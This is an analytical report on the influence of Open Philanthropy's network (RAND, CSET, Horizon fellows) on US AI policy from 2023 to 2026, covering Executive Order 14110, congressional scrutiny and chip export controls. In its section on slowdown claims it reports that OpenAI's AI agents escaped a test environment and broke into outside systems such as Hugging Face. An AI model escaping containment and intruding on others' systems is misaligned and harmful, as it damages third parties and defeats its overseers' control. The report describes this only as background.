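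Both men pointed out that other organisations also paid for technology fellows in Congress, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Bordelon examined that programme next, reporting in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* on 3 December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had given substantial support to a group of six AI fellows. The fellows' hosts included Heinrich and Rounds, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, described how Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had also indirectly paid staff of the White House science office.

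These precedents make Horizon look less unusual, but they do not resolve the objection from Stretton, whose rule would exclude the AAAS fellows too. They also make it hard to single out Open Philanthropy. If Congress enforced such a rule, it would need another way to get technical advice. Zwetsloot himself said he hoped permanent in-house experts would one day make programmes like Horizon's unnecessary.

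### RAND and Executive Order 14110

The evidence of influence is stronger at RAND, where researchers wrote policy proposals and sent drafts to the government. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked with Matheny in the White House, drew up a detailed plan for AI licensing to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. On 19 April he emailed the plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by Pierre Omidyar of eBay, and said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already received it.

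Alstott told the recipients that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep the document and its author's name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed to Bordelon that Alstott had sent the email and said the document was not yet final. Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND in the same month, but Hiday said the funder's money had no bearing on the recommendations, and the timing alone does not show that it did. The request for confidentiality is more awkward for RAND than the timing, because dozens of congressional staff could consider a proposal that its opponents could not see.

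Alstott argued publicly for strict oversight at a Senate hearing on 19 September, where CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, also testified. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told senators that existing AI models could already help people outside governments plan biological attacks, and proposed government oversight of the hardware, training and release of powerful models. Senator Mitt Romney said that this and other testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

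President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons or could copy itself.

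Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (steps of arithmetic). Alstott had described this as several times more than any earlier AI system had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

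The order did not require companies to get a licence, but Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that it captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The table compares the order with the recommendations.

| Alstott, September 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them and check the identity of customers doing very large computations | Owners report large clusters. Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers training certain large models |
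| Compulsory security for developers, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Developers report their security measures, above 10²⁶ operations |
| Independent safety assessments, with unsafe models held back | Developers report their own test results. No power to hold back a model |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No such protection in sections 4.2 to 4.7 |
| Identity checks on customers of gene synthesis companies | A framework to encourage screening, including of customers |
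| Compulsory screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | Screening encouraged. Federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow the framework |

Cruz overstated the match. The order covered Alstott's subjects, but it usually requested information or encouraged good practice where Alstott wanted binding requirements. The closest resemblance is the figure of 10²⁶, which suggests a connection, although Alstott and White House officials could have taken such a round number from the same discussions. The order also dealt with some present harms, for instance by directing Commerce to report on ways of labeling AI-generated content and of preventing AI from producing child sexual abuse material.

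The evidence that RAND took part is more direct. According to Cruz's letter, which relies on a mid-December 2023 article by Bordelon, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts could be true, since officials may rewrite or discard much of a long draft. Outsiders can't tell how much of RAND's text remained in the order without seeing the drafts.

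Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting at which some RAND employees raised concerns about this work. Schreckinger wrote that some employees feared RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy. RAND said Open Philanthropy's funding did not influence the substance of its recommendations.

In September 2025 a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. This fits the earlier statements if Matheny knew about the work but did none of it personally. Even then, he had some part in the ideas, since Alstott wrote that the September testimony built on Matheny's evidence to Congress, and Matheny had publicly recommended licensing to the House Science Committee.

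### The later articles and their reception

In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Bordelon portrayed effective altruists in Washington as a subculture. An anonymous biosecurity researcher called their arrival "an epic infiltration", and others described group houses, polyamory and something like a cult. These details made the article memorable, but they aren't evidence that effective altruists influenced policy.

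The article's most specific claim about money came from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher formerly at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Connell said superiors there had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic biological risks so as to win future Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale threats "long predated" its first grant from the foundation, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. If Connell was right, the foundation's money affected which subjects researchers studied, which editorial independence does not prevent, though her account was about the Johns Hopkins centre and not CSET or RAND.

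Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, defended it in the same article. He said effective altruists had taken AI risk seriously "when it wasn't on anyone's radar" and that Washington could deal with present and future dangers together.

In February 2024, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that two nonprofits with money from Open Philanthropy and similar funders, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had begun to lobby directly. Each had spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of 2023. The Center for AI Policy wanted permits for "high-risk" systems and a regulator that could pause AI projects in an emergency. Both sums were small for Washington, where Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in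 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023).

Other outlets sometimes repeated Bordelon's findings in stronger terms. Four days after the first article, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, although much of Bordelon's information came from public web pages. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) said that RAND's work had included drafting the final documents. That goes further than RAND's own account or Bordelon's, as Cruz's letter reports it.

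Many effective altruists complained that the series unfairly portrayed long-debated arguments about AI risk as careless speculation, though some accepted that the board seats, investments and marriage raised a reasonable question about conflicts of interest. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to Bordelon's later *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, objected that he treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". This is a fair criticism of the tone of *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, but Bordelon had also investigated the AAAS fellows and the companies that helped pay for them.

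### From access to outcomes

Bordelon documented the network's access to policymakers. He named offices with Horizon fellows, confirmed Alstott's email and reported that RAND had supplied drafts for the executive order. It is an inference that this access changed what the government did, and the evidence is stronger for some decisions than others. RAND probably affected the details of section 4, since it supplied text and the White House adopted a similar scheme. For Congress, Bordelon reported the fellows' positions and critics' worries, but gave no example of a senator who changed a vote or a bill because of a fellow.

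The licensing debate is a useful test because licensing was the policy that most alarmed the critics. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI Task Force, called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path" in April 2024 and said that scepticism was spreading among his colleagues. Lieu, his co-chair, had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by such models, but now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would prevent. Bordelon linked this change to a campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. That link is also an inference, since Obernolte and Lieu may simply have found the arguments against licensing more convincing.

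The companies and their allies also said that strict safety rules would hand America's lead in AI to China. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35* quoted Politico's description of an effort to "get lawmakers to worry about China instead". Jacobin had accused Open Philanthropy's network of stoking hostility to China, but in this dispute the network's opponents used fear of China to argue against rules that some of its grantees wanted.

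## Republican scrutiny and the network's response, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas used press reports about Open Philanthropy's network to begin a congressional inquiry. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees science and technology policy. On 1 July he wrote to four agencies about staff paid by outside organisations, and on 13 September he wrote to Jason Matheny about RAND's part in Executive Order 14110. Democrats controlled the Senate, so Cruz could ask for documents but not compel anyone to produce them.

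### Cruz's letters to the agencies and RAND

The July letters went to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. The executive order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. In April 2024 the White House said they had finished everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that agencies had made up the shortfall by borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), and that the organisations paying those staff were influencing policy through them.

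In the letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz cited a New York Post article as revealing that Dustin Moskovitz was paying fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and Commerce. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. That doesn't follow, because Moskovitz gives through a foundation and the letter does not show that an AI company paid any of these fellows. Cruz also named Paul Christiano of the government's AI Safety Institute, who had once run a team at OpenAI, but that past job does not show that OpenAI was still paying him.

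Cruz had a stronger case about secrecy. Agencies don't have to report IPA assignments to the federal personnel office, so Congress had no list of who was working where. Cruz asked for one by 15 July, with each person's title, office, duties and written agreement. He also asked how many permanent staff the department had hired or moved to AI work, which would have shown whether ordinary reassignments explained the puzzle. His staff had already contacted Commerce and received no response.

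The letter to RAND was broader and more hostile. Cruz described the executive order as a plan to control speech, and linked it to misinformation research RAND had done for the Department of Homeland Security. He also argued that RAND was close to companies that would benefit from the order. His evidence included Matheny's seats on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Horizon's board, and $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023.

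Cruz's $16 million figure is correct, but two of his other claims are not. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Matheny was also no longer on Anthropic's trust, having left in December 2023, nine months before the letter, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

Cruz gave Matheny two weeks to explain RAND's role in the order and to name everyone at RAND who had worked on it. He also wanted the names of RAND staff paid by another organisation since January 2021, and details of federal contracts on misinformation or AI. He asked for a list of meetings as well, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Any replies from RAND or the agencies do not appear to be public. Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, but President Trump revoked the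 order that month.

Cruz's most testable claim was that the order "captures all six" of Jeff Alstott's recommendations to the Senate. Section 4 has no safe harbour for companies that share safety problems, and on the other five subjects it was usually weaker than Alstott had proposed. The texts differ in detail as well:

- **Computing clusters.** Alstott suggested that owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do roughly 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵, so the order reached only clusters of about 50,000 to 100,000 such chips.
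- **Safety assessments.** Alstott wanted independent reviews before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The order told the Department of Homeland Security to study AI's role in chemical, biological and nuclear threats and to recommend rules, which left the question of compulsory evaluations for later.
- **Synthetic DNA.** Alstott proposed compulsory screening of orders above a set length, for example 50 base pairs (units of genetic code). The order set no length and asked officials to work out which sequences were dangerous.

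In December 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British organisation, should register as a foreign agent. The Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). A draft government guide on the misuse of AI models also cited the Centre several times. Much of this activity was public, and the citations show only that officials had read the Centre's work.

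### Fellows in Republican offices

In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also taken Horizon fellows. These placements don't fit well with Cruz's picture of a network serving one administration, but they mean the question of influence applied to both parties.

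The Examiner, a conservative news outlet, focused on chip exports. It found two profiles on Horizon's website that mentioned export controls. One fellow had supported work on them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles are better evidence than job titles because Horizon itself described the work, but neither identifies a rule or bill that the fellow changed.

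The most prominent example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, who had a Horizon fellow in his office while it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. The Senate added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final bill in December 2025.

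The Examiner did not show that the fellow had any role in the bill, and Banks's office did not answer when asked. Many Republicans wanted to restrict chip sales to China for military reasons, so Banks did not need a fellow to suggest the idea. A fellow may still have helped with the details, but only drafts, emails or testimony from the office could confirm or rule that out.

Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that host offices direct the fellows' work. An anonymous person close to the institute said fellows disagreed about export controls and some were sceptical of effective altruism. This person relied on social contact with fellows, but some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

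The article also helps show how much Horizon relied on its first funder, a detail Horizon's director had not given Politico. The Examiner reported that Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year of independence, although the gift may have been meant to last several years.

The Examiner also quoted Matheny telling an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". The Biden administration tightened its chip controls that month. Matheny's remark is direct evidence that RAND contributed to the debate, but as RAND's president addressing staff, he had reason to stress its importance, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a statistic to drafting a rule.

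### Who paid Ben Buchanan

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which used government documents released under the Freedom of Information Act to examine how Ben Buchanan of CSET joined the White House. According to the article, Matheny, who was then working at the White House, hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

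Critics of such posts usually object that a donor pays an official's wages. The IPA allows that, but in Buchanan's case taxpayers bore the cost by reimbursing Georgetown, which only advanced the money for a few weeks at a time. Open Philanthropy therefore did not pay for Buchanan's government work, even indirectly. His case differs from a Horizon placement in which Horizon pays the salary.

Buchanan still had other ties through his post at Georgetown, his earlier work at a centre that depended on Open Philanthropy, and that centre's former director, to whom he owed his White House job. He told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean the centre or its donors dictated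 an official's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

The article's suggestion of a financial motive is weaker. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and Anthropic later supported export controls on chips. But CSET's researchers had been recommending controls on chipmaking equipment since 2020, before Anthropic existed. The investment can't be why they took that position, though it later gave their main funder a stake in a company that shared it.

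The Examiner also wrote that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". This could mislead readers, because the October 2022 controls on China stayed in place. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a different rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. That rule would have extended licensing to most of the world and limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration later loosened the China controls, and in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, more powerful than those previously allowed, to approved customers in China.

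### A new name and conservative partners

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and presented the change as part of a plan to work with more donors besides Good Ventures. The new name also separated it from a decade of press coverage, but no published evidence shows that this was the reason.

Moskovitz responded more directly to the charge of self-interest. In 2025 he transferred his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Examiner. He could no longer profit personally if a policy raised Anthropic's value, but his charity would have more to give away.

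Despite the criticism, Open Philanthropy funded work on chip controls. In May 2025, the month Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, announced a project on how chips reach prohibited buyers. *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) describes a plan to investigate why companies fail to comply and to design stronger enforcement across several agencies. It does not give the size of the grant.

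This grant is much more specific than the money that launched CSET. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a centre whose researchers chose their own recommendations, so the foundation's view of export controls was hard to infer. By 2025 it was supporting a project whose stated purpose was to make chip controls work better. This is the clearest sign that the foundation itself favoured the controls, and not only people it had funded.

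Horizon meanwhile worked more closely with conservative institutions. In August 2026 it held a three-day workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, for people considering careers in AI policy. The announcement, reproduced in Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*, covers export controls, China, and subjects important to the right, such as free speech and protecting children online. Some of the 42 attendees at the previous year's workshop now work at or with the Trump White House's science office, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, or Heritage.

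A programme that places people in government needs good relations with whoever is in power, so these partnerships could be a political defence, a practical necessity or a sincere effort to serve both parties. The partnerships also give conservatives a say in whom Horizon introduces to Washington. The Foundation for American Innovation runs its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which some workshop participants later joined.

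In April 2026, both research institutions were led by people with ties to the network's early years. Matheny was still RAND's president when RAND (2026) announced three new trustees that month. At CSET, Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before helping to found the centre, replaced Dewey Murdick in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate in April 2026. Georgetown University's undated profile, *Helen Toner*, omits "interim" from her title, but the university does not appear to have announced a permanent appointment.

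### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Several leading figures in AI had just called for slower development because of the risk of catastrophe, and Trump dismissed such fears as a hoax. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's research, called the thinking behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism.

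Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, having sought limits on military uses of its models. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were also targeting the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally. Neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, although Scribner notes close ties between the movement and the company's early staff and funders.

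Forlini suggests that officials used culture-war language to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Effective altruists are an easy target, since about 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement were left-leaning. The tactic may not have worked. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, though a single poll cannot show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind.

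The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch effective altruism, replied in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026). He pointed to $1.4 billion that donors had given through the charity evaluator GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives. His reply answers the caricature of a movement indifferent to people, but it doesn't address the officials' complaint about the movement's work on AI policy.

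Officials said that effective altruists would make America fall behind China, yet people from this network had spent years trying to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Different strategies partly explain this apparent contradiction. The administration wanted American companies to develop AI as fast as possible, whereas many in the network wanted to slow China so that American companies would have time to be careful. People with that aim could support both strict export controls and a pause at home, but the administration saw a pause as giving up the lead to China.

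The two sides had also come to disagree about selling chips to China. Officials who favoured some sales argued that these would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. CSET's Carrick Flynn had made a similar argument against broad chip controls in 2020, although he wanted strict controls on chipmaking equipment alongside the sales. By 2025 the foundation was funding tighter enforcement of chip controls while Trump was relaxing them. Republicans were divided too, since Banks had tried to restrict the sales that the White House wanted to expand.

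### Claims of a coordinated slowdown

On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated AI slowdown. The alleged campaign followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that more than 1,200 of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wang (2026) wrote in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that two congressmen introduced AI bills two days later. Within a week, employees of the leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

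Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the letter, and Wang traced their leaders and donors to the movement. Page Hedley of Guidelight had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and advised the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. These connections are real but indirect, and they don't show that Coefficient Giving planned or paid for the letter.

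Some of the links are weaker still. Wang noted that Hedley had worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. But Hedley joined Longview in 2024, after the fund had collapsed in 2022. Wang also counted Steven Adler's earlier work for the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, although the institute promotes technological progress and seems unlikely to support a slowdown campaign.

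The speed of the response suggests that some people had proposals ready, which is normal in politics and is not evidence that the alarm was insincere. Ted Lieu, one of the congressmen, had said in 2024 that he wanted to know exactly what threat an AI law would prevent. When he introduced his bill after the break-in, he said that the danger was "no longer theoretical". A concrete threat explains his bill at least as well as the donations from Anthropic that Wang mentioned.

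### Safety funding and AI shares

The foundation's growing connection to AI companies raises a harder question than the links described in the Stanford Review. In September 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicted that fortunes made in AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the projection covered all donors and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

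Coefficient Giving pays for some of the outside scrutiny of AI companies. It funds the nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming dependent on the market value of the companies it examines. If share prices fall, safety researchers may lose money just when they have found something seriously wrong.

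Critics in 2023 feared that Open Philanthropy would promote regulation to protect companies in which its donors had invested. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares could gain from rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals. But it would probably lose from the general slowdown that Trump's officials accused effective altruists of wanting, because a slowdown would reduce the value of the whole industry. People who rely on AI wealth and support a slowdown are arguing against their financial interest, and the test of their independence will be whether they keep doing so as that wealth grows.
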